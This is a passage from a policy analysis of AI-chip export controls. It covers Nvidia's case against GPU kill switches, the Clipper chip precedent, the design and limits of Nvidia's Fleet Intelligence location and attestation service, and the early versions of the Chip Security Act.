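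Fear of dependence explains more of the record than either reading does alone. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* notes that China's government is wary of American control over its supply of high-end GPUs.

Washington can cut off sales of AI chips to China without a backdoor. It blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July by changing a licensing rule. Beijing has behaved much as a government worried about such reversals would. It has let its companies have enough chips to stay competitive, but not so many that a cut-off would be disastrous, and has kept a market open for Chinese suppliers.

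The effect of a better-designed monitoring scheme would depend on which of the three motives lies behind China's objections. Officials who fear sabotage might accept a chip proven unable to receive a shutdown command, especially if Chinese inspectors could examine its firmware. Those who fear dependence would gain little, because the next shipment would still need Washington's permission. If the aim is to win concessions or protect Chinese chipmakers, no technical assurance from Nvidia will be enough. If China admits the H200s in Hong Kong after a published inspection, that would be evidence that security had been the obstacle. Admitting them after a trade deal, without an inspection, would suggest that it had not.

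## Nvidia's case against kill switches and backdoors, August 2025

Nvidia published its defence on 5 August 2025, five days after the CAC's summons, in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber Jr., who wrote it, was Nvidia's chief security officer and had previously worked in technology and security for the US government for more than ten years. He opposed "built-in controls that can remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent", which he said some pundits and policymakers wanted to require.

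That description fits few of the proposals that American researchers had published. A timed ping does not disable a chip, and although Petrie's lapsing licence would, the owner would know about it from having to keep requesting new licences. Reber does not mention location checks, remote attestation or the Chip Security Act in the post. He mentions spyware, the accusation closest to secret reporting, only in the title and closing lines, with no argument about it in between. How far his case applies to a chip that only reports on itself therefore depends on the reasons he gives.

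### The argument in five premises

Reber does not number his reasons, but they come down to these:

1. A built-in control is a single point of failure, so one weakness can compromise or shut down a whole system.
2. Hackers and hostile governments will find the control and use it.
3. A control in the hardware is a permanent flaw, which nobody can patch away after the sale.
4. The mere existence of such controls destroys buyers' trust in American technology.
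5. Optional software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent is different in kind, and acceptable.

Reber concludes that chips should not have kill switches or backdoors and that governments should not ask for them. The table applies each premise to the ladder of intrusiveness from the first section, except for owner-only monitoring, which he does not object to.

| Premise | Remote off-switch (rung 6) | Lapsing licence (rung 5) | Compulsory reports (rungs 3 and 4) | Voluntary reports (rung 2) |
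| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single point of failure | Applies fully | Applies if the issuer fails | Chips keep running | Chips keep running |
| Attackers will use it | They could stop chips | They could block renewals | They could steal data or enter the host computer | Same, but the owner can opt out |
| Nobody can patch it | Applies to silicon | Applies to silicon | Hardly applies to software | Hardly applies to software |
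| Buyers lose trust | Applies fully | Applies fully | Depends on the buyer and on who gets the reports | Hardly applies |
| Optional software is acceptable | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt, because not optional | Exempt |

Nvidia's argument is strongest against a remote off-switch, because anyone who stole the credentials for one could stop every chip it controlled. Reber points out that Nvidia GPUs are in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, but most of these examples are irrelevant if the target is the Chip Security Act. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft bill covers data-centre chips and excludes consumer hardware and edge devices.

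If chips need licences that expire, a thief with the issuer's signing key could give licences to smugglers but could not cancel those already in honest owners' chips. The danger to honest owners is that the issuer goes offline, or an attacker knocks it offline, and working chips stop as each licence expires. If the server that collects location reports goes down, the verifier temporarily cannot check where the chips are, but they keep computing.

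Nvidia already has a central secret of the kind Reber warns about, which is the key it uses to sign firmware. Its chips accept firmware signed with that key, so someone who stole it could write an update that disabled them. The "timely patching" Reber praises also depends on Nvidia's ability to sign updates. He would presumably answer that the owner decides whether to install an update. That distinction is reasonable, but it means he objects to control without the owner's consent rather than to central control as such.

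Whether Reber's claim about patching holds depends on where the feature is implemented. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) supports him on hardware, noting that a flaw in chips' security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says manufacturers could deliver timed location checks in a firmware and software update, and a later update could then repair or remove them. Reber's own examples, Spectre and Meltdown, give his claim little support. They were flaws in the hardware of ordinary computer processors, and the industry dealt with them largely through software and microcode updates, with some loss of speed.

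The premise about trust extends to less intrusive features than Nvidia's other premises do, because it doesn't depend on what a feature does. Transformer suggests that backdoors and tracking create the same problem for Nvidia, which is distrust among overseas customers. The H20 is some evidence for this, since Beijing accused Nvidia without publishing proof that the chip contained either. But it also complicates Nvidia's argument, because it means that leaving a feature out does not guarantee trust. CSIS draws a parallel with the F-35 fighter. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or retreated from purchases, partly over American control through the aircraft's software, though cost was another reason.

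Trust may also depend on who asks for the feature. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons for verifying location, but objects to a government mandate because it would suggest growing US control over American AI technology. On this view, a buyer could welcome a signed location reply as protection against theft but resent the same reply as a condition of sale.

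Reber rejects the comparison between a GPU kill switch and a phone's "remote wipe" because the phone's owner chooses and controls the feature. He endorses optional software for diagnostics, performance monitoring and bug reporting, provided that customers know about it and consent. Voluntary reports to the maker clearly meet these conditions, even if they include a rough location.

Compulsory reporting does not meet Reber's conditions for acceptable software, because one of them is that the software be optional. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the word "optional", which begins the sentence in Reber's post. A timed ping can be open software that the owner can monitor, which would meet most of his conditions, but it is not optional if the owner must run it.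 Failing to qualify for this exemption does not make compulsory reporting a backdoor, however. Reber approves of optional software and condemns remote shutdown, but he does not say whether compulsory, read-only reporting, which falls between the two, is acceptable.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's main historical evidence is the Clipper chip, the National Security Agency (NSA) device that CNAS had also cited as a warning. The White House announced it in April 1993 as a way to give the public strong encryption that the police could still unlock. Under a system called "key escrow", the government kept a copy of each chip's secret key. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, explain that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department were each to hold half of every key, so that neither could unlock anything alone.

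A call between two Clipper telephones would have gone like this:

1. The phones agree on a session key, an 80-bit secret for this one conversation.
2. The sending chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own unit key, the one the two agencies hold in halves.
3. It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, and encrypts the whole with a "family key" that all the chips share. The result is a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
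4. The receiving chip refuses to decrypt the call until it gets a LEAF with a correct checksum.
5. An investigator who has tapped the line opens the LEAF with the family key, reads the serial number, obtains both halves of the unit key, and uses it to recover the session key.

The fourth step was the weak point. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that the LEAF contained the session key. It could check only the checksum. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, realised that the 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit block had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could cheat by generating random blocks and testing them on his own chip until one passed.

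Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, timed this on a prototype card that the NSA had given him. Each try took about 38 milliseconds, so an average search took

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

The other chip accepted the forged block as valid, but the block was useless to the police. Forging one took too long for a telephone call but was tolerable for email or stored files, and Blaze built a file-encryption program that used the method. He calculated that 60 cards working in parallel would cut the wait to less than 45 seconds.

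Reber writes that researchers found flaws that "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software". This is imprecise at best, because Blaze's attack let users escape the backdoor, and he stated that none of his methods would let an attacker read anyone's encrypted traffic. He even thought they made users safer in one sense, since they removed the LEAF as a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, is less accurate than Reber when it says that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". The Clipper flaw shows that people can evade a compulsory control aimed at them, which should worry a regulator more than a chip's owner.

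Clipper's key database was the main danger to users. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) calls it a very attractive target for eavesdroppers and argues that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). Reber's complaint about "centralized vulnerabilities" is right here, because anyone who obtained the family key and both halves of the unit keys could have read the traffic of every Clipper user they could tap.

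Clipper also failed to sell. AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device in 1992 that used an ordinary cipher. The government persuaded the company to use Clipper instead and promised to buy a significant number of the devices at more than $1,000 each. No other company ever built a full product around Clipper. Although Clipper was formally voluntary, only two of the 320 public comments on it were favourable, according to Kehl and colleagues. AT&T itself belonged to a group of 26 large computer companies that criticised the plan's economics.

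Historians have not settled which of these problems caused the Clipper chip to fail. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow to a proposal already under attack from privacy advocates and industry. Blaze, replying to a magazine profile of the NSA's former director, attributed the chip's abandonment to technical flaws rather than privacy complaints, and the wider failure of encryption controls to cheap software. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a scholarly review, lists several explanations, including legal challenges and industry's fears for its global growth, and finds that earlier research had done little to weigh them against each other. Clipper therefore doesn't prove that distrust alone will make a product fail.

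Clipper is a poor technical analogy for a signed location reply. The LEAF was designed to let a third party read private conversations. A location reply reveals only a rough distance, and the verifier's public keys cannot decrypt anything, so a thief who copied all of them could not read any customer's data. Blaze's guessing attack would also fail, because a modern signature is hundreds of bits long rather than 16.

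CAIS Action Fund makes much the same case. It says that timed pings need no new hardware, cannot access the data on a chip, and would be part of an open process run by companies, whereas Clipper relied on a secret algorithm. The claim of openness needs some qualification, because Nvidia has published little about its attestation system. Blaze's experience is a good reason to ask it to publish more. A panel of outside experts had reviewed Clipper's cipher and found it strong, but the mistake was in the surrounding protocol and came to light after the NSA let an outsider experiment with the hardware.

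The comparison with Clipper works better for an off-switch, because whoever held the switch would have a central secret that gave them power over every chip in use. For any of the mechanisms, the commercial bargain is also similar. In 1993 American companies could rarely export strong encryption, and the government offered to let them do so if they adopted key escrow. The researchers who proposed looser export rules for AI chips with security features were suggesting a similar exchange. Foreign governments disliked the earlier one. Kehl and colleagues report that when the US government promoted a successor to Clipper abroad in 1997, the European Commission rejected it as bad for privacy and growth and probably ineffective.

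Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives than buyers of encryption had, though. By 1999 more than 500 foreign companies were making or distributing encryption products, and good software cost little or nothing. In AI chips, Transformer judged Huawei to be far behind its American rivals in quality and scale. CSIS thinks that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain from distrust of American chips, but it names no product of theirs that could replace an Nvidia data-centre GPU. While alternatives remain this limited, many customers who dislike a reporting requirement will probably accept it.

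### What a reporting channel could expose

Reber says little about remote reporting, so the best case against it comes from Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and analysts at CSIS. They raise three risks that apply even if no one builds a kill switch.

One risk of remote reporting is that it gives intruders more places to try to get in. The program on the host computer that carries the GPU's messages must exchange data with an outside server and have permission to query the GPU. A bug in that program could give an intruder access to the host, where stopping the GPU might be easy even if the reporting system itself has no command to do so. If every data centre runs the same program, they all have the same bug. CSIS warns that "calling home" could open the way to surveillance or sabotage.

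CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks would use attestation functions already in the chips, "introducing no new hardware vulnerabilities". But problems are more likely to arise in the software. A better reply is that engineers could keep the program very small. It only needs to open an outgoing connection, pass a random number to the chip and return a signature, so an intruder would have much less to exploit than in the remote-management tools that data centres already run. The extra risk looks modest for a commercial cloud company. For a laboratory that keeps its machines off the internet, a compulsory connection would undo its main defence, and CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits as an alternative.

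O'Grady also fears that an attacker could steal the records and learn the locations of chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, including American ones, because manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad. If the function is software, however, American owners need not run it. CAIS Action Fund adds that companies would keep the data and alert the authorities only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that the location would be accurate only to about 50 miles. Even that accuracy is optimistic for a timed ping. To place a chip within 50 miles (about 80 km), the round trip, including the time the chip takes to sign, could take no more than 0.8 milliseconds, so a landmark server would have to be very close by.

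A chip's rough location reveals little, since large data centres are hard to hide. A list of which customer owns which chips is more revealing, particularly if it also records when the chips go offline. A list covering a whole country would give a foreign intelligence service a fair estimate of the computing power available to that country's army and laboratories. It would be no less attractive to steal if a company held it instead of a ministry. Its theft would do less damage than the theft of Clipper's database would have done, since the list can't be used to decrypt anything, and the verifier could reduce the damage further by discarding old reports.

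CAIS Action Fund also argues that chip operators already track each GPU's temperature and power use, and that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. It concludes that reporting location too would add little. That holds for customers who already send such measurements to Nvidia, but for an owner who keeps them on site, reporting location would be a new disclosure.

The hardest risk to answer is that lawmakers will require only reports at first and add control later. O'Grady cites section 4(b) of the Senate's version of the Chip Security Act, which requires two departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. CSIS describes a two-phase law that would require location checks within 180 days and might require further mechanisms within two years. Officials would also reconsider every year for three years whether to require new mechanisms,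 according to Neowin's *US wants to track location of your graphics cards and CPUs*.

O'Grady overstates this when he says manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. The bill's call for a study does not require them to install one, and its supporters point to a clause saying the bill should not be read as demanding one. But the suspicion has a good basis in what advocates of chip controls have written. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses chips that report their location alongside chips that lock themselves after tampering or need regular authorisation to keep working. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists location verification, networking limits and remote enforcement as features that states could require of the same chips. Bill Foster's plan in Congress had also paired tracking with control.

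Location reporting would probably increase the pressure for kill switches. If it showed a thousand smuggled chips running in Shenzhen, American inspectors couldn't go and collect them. Someone in Congress would ask why the chips were still on, and by then the reporting software would be in place and the manufacturer would know how to update it.

Clipper is a mild counterexample. Critics in 1993 feared that the government would make key escrow compulsory and outlaw other encryption. Instead, the government offered weaker and more flexible versions for several years, then gave up and relaxed its export rules. Resistance from industry and the public was a large part of the reason, which suggests that a mandate can shrink when powerful customers dislike it. A foreign owner with no vote and no lobbyist in Washington has less reason to be reassured. A clause in a statute would protect that owner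 until Congress amended it. A design in which the reporting program has no permission to slow or stop the GPU would help more, if the owner could inspect it and refuse any update that changed it.

### AMD, Intel and the cloud companies

Nvidia seems to be the only large American chipmaker to have argued this case at length under its own name. CSIS describes Nvidia, AMD and Intel as cautious in public, neither openly opposing nor endorsing the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD, strongly opposes the bill on grounds of cost and trust, according to NBC News. This suggests AMD has similar worries, but members of a trade body don't necessarily agree with every position it takes.

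The same caution applies to the cloud companies, which would have to run the reporting software on their own machines. Google belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade group that opposes the bill. ITI (2025) warned that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as "tracking-free". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a year later ITI claimed a broad consensus of its members against the bill. However, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and supports the bill, was leaving the group over the issue.

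Microsoft publicly supported a different measure, the GAIN AI Act, and officials in Amazon's cloud unit supported it privately, while Google and Meta took no position, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. The bill would make chipmakers fill American orders before foreign ones. It would help large American buyers get chips and would not require the chips to report anything, so the companies' positions on it don't show what they think of location checks.

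### One promise to Washington and Beijing

Reber's post addressed both the Chinese and American governments. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) presents it as reassurance for Chinese regulators and the public. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* describes it as a response to American lawmakers too, and Notebookcheck also treats it as addressing both. The wording supports this broader reading, because Reber both informs Beijing that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and argues to Congress that they should not have them. Reber ends by saying that trustworthy systems "never will be" built with such features.

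Nvidia cannot guarantee that "never" to China, because it has to obey American law, which Congress could change. The promise still makes it harder for Nvidia to compromise in Washington. If Nvidia accepted even a narrow off-switch, say for chips that a court had found to be stolen, it would confirm the CAC's suspicion, and every foreign customer could quote Reber's post back at it. Nvidia might reassure Beijing by letting Chinese inspectors examine its firmware in detail, but American officials would probably worry that the inspectors were learning how to defeat export controls.

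Open, read-only reporting is the main thing Nvidia can still offer Washington without contradicting its post. Beijing may not see such reporting as harmless. Twelve days after the post, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that the American bill provided for a remote kill switch. This presented a feasibility study as a requirement, much as O'Grady had done. Readers who believe that tracking always comes with shutdown will not be much reassured by a chip that only reports.

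By late 2026 Nvidia was speaking more directly to Washington. Huang, back as chief executive, called protecting US national security one of the company's "core priorities" when he announced measures that included compulsory monitoring software for foreign GPU-rental companies (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Required reporting does not break the promise about kill switches. But Reber had approved only of software that customers could choose to run, and the foreign companies covered by the new rule no longer have that choice.

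## Nvidia's voluntary monitoring software, December 2025 to May 2026

Four months after Reber's post, Nvidia previewed software that met the conditions he had set. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built a tool to estimate its chips' locations and had been demonstrating it privately. Nvidia gave more details in a blog post the next day. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) carries Reuters' account of both. Customers would choose whether to install the software. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free of charge.

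Nvidia had to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments at the time. The White House and members of both parties in Congress wanted measures against smuggling, and the Justice Department had brought criminal cases over the alleged smuggling of more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. In the same week, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, where the CAC had already questioned the company about tracking functions. The software was convenient for Nvidia because US officials could regard it as a location check and foreign customers could regard it as a maintenance aid.

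In its blog post, Nvidia describes the software only as a maintenance aid. Operators could use it to catch power spikes, hotspots, failing parts and mismatched software. Nvidia does not mention smuggling or export controls in the post, and the public learned of the location function from an Nvidia official who spoke to Reuters. Nvidia also writes that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The denial of tracking covers only hardware, and the new service estimates location in software.

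The service was also useful for maintenance. One overheating rack or faulty driver can stall a job running on thousands of GPUs, so an owner might well install the service without caring about export controls. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN both tried it before its release.

### From the chip to the dashboard

Fleet Intelligence consists of a program called the agent, which runs on the owner's computers, and a cloud service, which Nvidia operates. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, *Architecture* and *Usage* together describe the flow of data.

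1. The owner logs in to Nvidia's cloud platform and creates an enrolment token, which works like a temporary password for adding machines. The owner then installs the agent on each computer that holds GPUs.
2. The owner runs a command that enrols the computer. Nvidia's service exchanges the token for a credential, which the agent uses from then on.
3. The agent collects readings through the GPU's driver and Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), Nvidia's existing diagnostic tool. These cover power, temperature, memory errors, how hard each GPU is working and the state of the links between GPUs. The agent, which builds on an open-source monitoring program called GPUd, also examines the host computer's processor, disks, network and operating system.
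4. The agent sends the readings over the internet to Nvidia's cloud.
5. Nvidia's service looks for signs of trouble and shows the results on a dashboard, where a new machine appears within about five minutes. The owner can browse the whole fleet, download reports and ask for alerts by email or Slack.

An owner can use the agent without enrolling. The agent can write its readings to files or pass them to the owner's monitoring tools, and nothing then needs to go to Nvidia. The same program can therefore provide owner-only monitoring (rung 1 of the ladder) or voluntary reports to the maker (rung 2).

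Owners who have chosen to enrol give Nvidia much more information than most location-check proposals, such as a compulsory timed ping, would require. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* lists the fields in each machine's record, which include each GPU's serial number and the computer's name, public and private internet addresses, software versions, latitude and longitude.

### Estimating the location

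The Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would estimate location from the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services can. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service combines this delay with "other technical measurements". Nvidia's documentation lists a city, a country and coordinates for each machine but does not explain how the service calculates them.

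One of the other measurements may be the machine's public internet address, which websites routinely use to estimate a visitor's city. This is a guess, but it affects how reliable the location is, because an owner can route traffic through another country and appear to have an address there. Timing is harder to fake, as the first section explained.

Estimating location from timing is also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that ping-based methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and only with a timing server in or near the same city as the chip. With a server several hundred kilometres away, the method might distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one Malaysian data centre from another. CSET adds that knowing a chip's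 location does not reveal who is using it, so these methods cannot detect a Chinese company renting GPUs abroad.

What Nvidia can infer from the delay also depends on which message it times. In the IAPS proposal, the chip signs the reply, so the delay sets a maximum distance to that particular chip. If Nvidia times ordinary messages from the agent, the delay sets a maximum distance to the computer running the agent, and Nvidia has to trust that computer to report which GPUs it contains. Reuters reported that the software would use the GPUs' confidential-computing features, which suggests that Nvidia intended to link the location to a signed reply, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether it does.

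The dashboard also shows a location that is easily confused with the estimate. Owners can group machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. Since version 1.4.2, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the owner's agent has supplied the zone's name and Nvidia's service has only displayed it. A machine therefore appears in a zone called "Johor" because its owner typed that name.

### The integrity check

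The service also uses the remote attestation described in the first section to check whether someone has altered a GPU's firmware. Nvidia identified the parts of this attestation when it announced the general release.

The agent uses Nvidia's Attestation SDK to get signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS compares the measurements with a Reference Integrity Manifest, a file of expected values that Nvidia produces for each new version of the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. NRAS then returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, which shows the result on the owner's dashboard.

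The record behind that result can show whether the signature was valid, whether Nvidia had revoked the certificate, whether the random number matched and which measurements differed from the expected values. An investigator could use these details to tell a replayed report from altered firmware. Besides a pass or a fail, the check can return statuses such as "Pending", "Unsupported" and "Unknown". Nvidia's sample record contains an error caused by a random number that failed to refresh, which looks like a software fault rather than tampering.

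Hiring another company as verifier can still mean relying on Nvidia's findings. Intel's attestation service, for example, can send a GPU's evidence to Nvidia's remote attestation service (NRAS) and copy the findings into its own certificate.

Passing the check proves little about the computer around the GPU. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the check applies to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, a mode in which the main processor can also prove what it is running. Intel advises that attesting the processor and the GPU together is more secure than attesting the GPU alone, because the GPU relies on the processor to establish trust and manage the data passing between them. Fleet Intelligence can show that a GPU's firmware is what Nvidia shipped, but not that the operating system or the agent itself is unmodified.

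### Which chips it covers

Nvidia's documents agree that the service monitors more kinds of chip than it attests.

| GPU generation | Examples | Monitoring | Integrity check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ampere | A100 | Since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H20, H200 | Since the general release | No |
| Blackwell | GB200 | Since the general release | Yes |
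| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Since the general release | Yes |

The H20 and the H200, the two chips at the centre of the dispute with China, are therefore outside the integrity check. In December 2025 the Nvidia official said that Blackwell chips had more security features for attestation than Hopper and Ampere chips, and that the company was examining options for the older generations. Nvidia later added both older generations to the monitoring service but not to the integrity check.

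Hopper chips can perform attestation, as the first section explained, so the limit is in Fleet Intelligence. The gap may exist because Nvidia built Hopper's attestation for customers who turn on confidential-computing mode, while Fleet Intelligence checks machines that have it off.

If a cloud company in Malaysia enrolled a thousand H200s, Nvidia would receive a serial number, temperature and power reading for each. The agent would read these from the host computer's software, and no H200 would sign anything as part of an integrity check. The records would be as good as signed ones only if the company were honest, because Nvidia would be relying on its word that the chips were there. Any location for the machines would also depend on the host.

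Nvidia said in November 2026 that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to Voltgrid News, the company gave no total for comparison. Nvidia also gave no breakdown by generation, so the number of chips that undergo the integrity check is unknown.

### When the reports stop

The agent sends different kinds of report at different intervals. Nvidia's *Configuration* gives the default settings and the owner's options.

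| Report | Default interval | What the owner can choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health readings | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Inventory of the machine | 1 hour | 5 minutes or longer, or none |
| Integrity check | 24 hours | 5 minutes or longer, or none |

The frequent health readings partly make up for the integrity check running only once a day. If someone unplugs a rack an hour after its check, the readings stop at once, although the next check is not due for 23 hours. Most of the proposals in the first section did not include reports anywhere near as frequent as one a minute. But the health readings are not equivalent to signed reports, because they show that the agent is working, not that a particular GPU is still attached to the computer.

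According to Nvidia's *Get nodes overview and states*, the dashboard marks a machine as online if it has a healthy signal and offline if it has any other signal or none. If the agent stops reporting, the machine is therefore shown as offline, but its GPU keeps working as before. The owner can see when the agent last checked in. A later version added a chart of the percentage of machines online over the past ten days, which would make the disappearance of a whole shipment easy to spot.

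An agent can stop reporting for many innocent reasons. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* tells owners to check whether a firewall is blocking the connection. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* also record three bugs in Nvidia's own software, all since fixed. A stalled driver could stop the agent from sending reports, and on some computers one undetected GPU prevented the agent from sending its first inventory of all the others. The third bug made the inventory show duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which could suggest to an export-control investigator that someone had copied a chip's identity.

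Owners can delete machines from the service by hand, and since version 1.7 they can have it remove any machine that has been offline for a period they choose. Nvidia's *List node removal history* describes a log of when each machine left and whether a person or the system removed it. A machine that leaves and enrols again may appear several times. Removed machines also stay in the inventory reports. The early user guide gives a default data retention period of 365 days, which the owner can change. Under that default, data could be deleted before a smuggling investigation begins, since an investigation can easily start more than a year after the chips have moved.

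Since version 1.5, owners have also been able to request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. The feature is presumably meant for showing the list to outsiders, such as a lender, an insurer or an export-control auditor, since a data-centre manager has little use for a signature on a list of the company's own machines. The signature proves that the report came from Nvidia's service and has not been edited since, but it does not make the data the agent originally sent any more reliable.

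### What each safeguard costs

Nvidia's design answers the main objections to phone-home features, and most of the answers make the service less useful for detecting tampering.

In December 2025, Nvidia responded to fears of a kill switch by saying that the software had no features that would let it "remotely control or take action on registered systems", and that its servers could not write data back to the chip. "There is no kill switch," it added. The agent reads settings but does not change them. This read-only design does not make the reports less informative. If a GPU enrolled in Singapore began reporting from Shenzhen, a read-only service would be as likely to detect the change as one with an off-switch, but nobody could then stop the chip remotely.

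Read-only software can still have security holes. Fleet Intelligence's agent is much larger than the minimal location program described in the previous section. The owner installs it with administrator rights, and it depends on several other Nvidia packages and examines most parts of the host computer. Nvidia tightened the agent's security in version 1.2, partly by blocking outside access to it in one type of installation. Owners who want only a location check would take on more risk than necessary.

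Nvidia responded to the suspicion of hidden functions by publishing the agent's code under a licence that allows anyone to inspect and modify it. The code was available by early March, about two months before the general release (Nvidia, 2026). Owners can also have the agent write sample output to a local file to see exactly what it would send. This makes the agent clearly more transparent than the attestation system.

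Nvidia has committed to open-sourcing only the agent, although TechSpot describes the whole platform as open source. The agent relies on GPU firmware and on a DCGM package with "proprietary" in its name, and it reports to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. An owner can therefore verify what data the agent sends, but not what Nvidia infers from it, including the GPUs' location. The agent's code also would not settle a Chinese official's suspicion that the chip contains a hidden circuit.

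Publishing the code does little harm to the integrity check, which relies on a secret key inside the GPU rather than on the program being secret. The unsigned readings are more vulnerable because an owner who can modify the agent, or the operating system beneath it, can influence what it reports. This would be true even if the code were secret, since the agent runs on the owner's machine and depends on data from it. An owner with the skill to extract a GPU's keys can weaken the signed evidence too.

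Nvidia has since reduced this dependence somewhat by adding a second source of data. The service can now collect information through a server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware and keeps working when the main operating system does not. This would make it easier to tell an ordinary software crash from a missing server. But the owner also controls that computer, and its records do not include the server's public internet address.

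Nvidia answers the charge of surveillance by pointing to customers' control over their own data. The preview described the data as "customer managed and customizable". Owners can leave out whole categories, such as machine details or error records, and can turn off the integrity check while still sending health readings. An owner in mainland China worried about sending data abroad could keep all of it on the premises.

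Owners who do send the data have less control over it. Under the default settings, Nvidia's servers may hold a year of minute-by-minute readings, enough to show when a laboratory started and finished its largest training runs. Nvidia also says it will collect anonymous fault data from all its customers to predict failures. Because Nvidia is an American company, an American court could presumably order it to produce the records, which is a concern for owners who fear the US government more than Nvidia.

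The owner's control also weakens monitoring. If an owner turns off the integrity check, a verifier cannot tell whether the reason was privacy, a recurring software fault or altered firmware. A fixed minimum report, containing perhaps only a chip's signed identity and a timed reply, would be harder to misread and would disclose less than the default settings do. But it would reduce the choice that the feature was meant to give owners.

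Nvidia met the demand for consent by making the service optional, and this choice did the most to limit its usefulness against smuggling. The preview called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and Reber had approved of optional software in almost the same terms. An owner who never installs the agent sends no signal. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* said that this might limit the software's effectiveness against smugglers. TechSpot judged the software unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling because operators could decline to take part.

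Owners can leave the service as easily as they can decline to join it. One command removes the agent, and another unenrols the machine by erasing its credentials and Nvidia's addresses, after which it sends nothing. Nvidia's instructions suggest using the second command when retiring a machine, switching to a different service or fixing a login problem, all of which honest owners do. The smuggler in the CNAS case could have enrolled the 2,400 chips in Malaysia to look respectable, then unenrolled them before shipping them to China and explained that the company was changing its monitoring tools. Nvidia would have had a record of when the chips were unenrolled but no grounds to object.

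Optional reporting has some value to investigators. If most honest owners enrol, inspectors can spend more time on the rest, and they have reason to ask about a sudden mass withdrawal even though owners are free to leave. Both uses depend on high enrolment, since refusing to enrol would be suspicious only if it were rare. A voluntary service can achieve high enrolment only if owners like the dashboard.

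Nvidia could close much of this gap without changing the software by making enrolment a condition of doing business. The preview described the service as optional but did not promise that it would stay optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that, by early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. The wider requirement that Martin reported followed at the end of that month.

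## The Chip Security Act and the campaign against it, May 2025 to November 2026

Owners can decline to install Fleet Intelligence, but the Chip Security Act would let the US government make some kind of check a condition of export, whether or not the owner or Nvidia agreed. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on 8 May 2025. A week later a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3447, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the group, and Bill Foster was one of its Democrats. The bill was not yet law by 5 December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

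The bill's sponsors have rewritten it several times, and the two sides often argue about different versions.

### Four versions of the bill

Cotton's original Senate bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require that advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, have location verification before export. It did not specify a method. Companies with export licences would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

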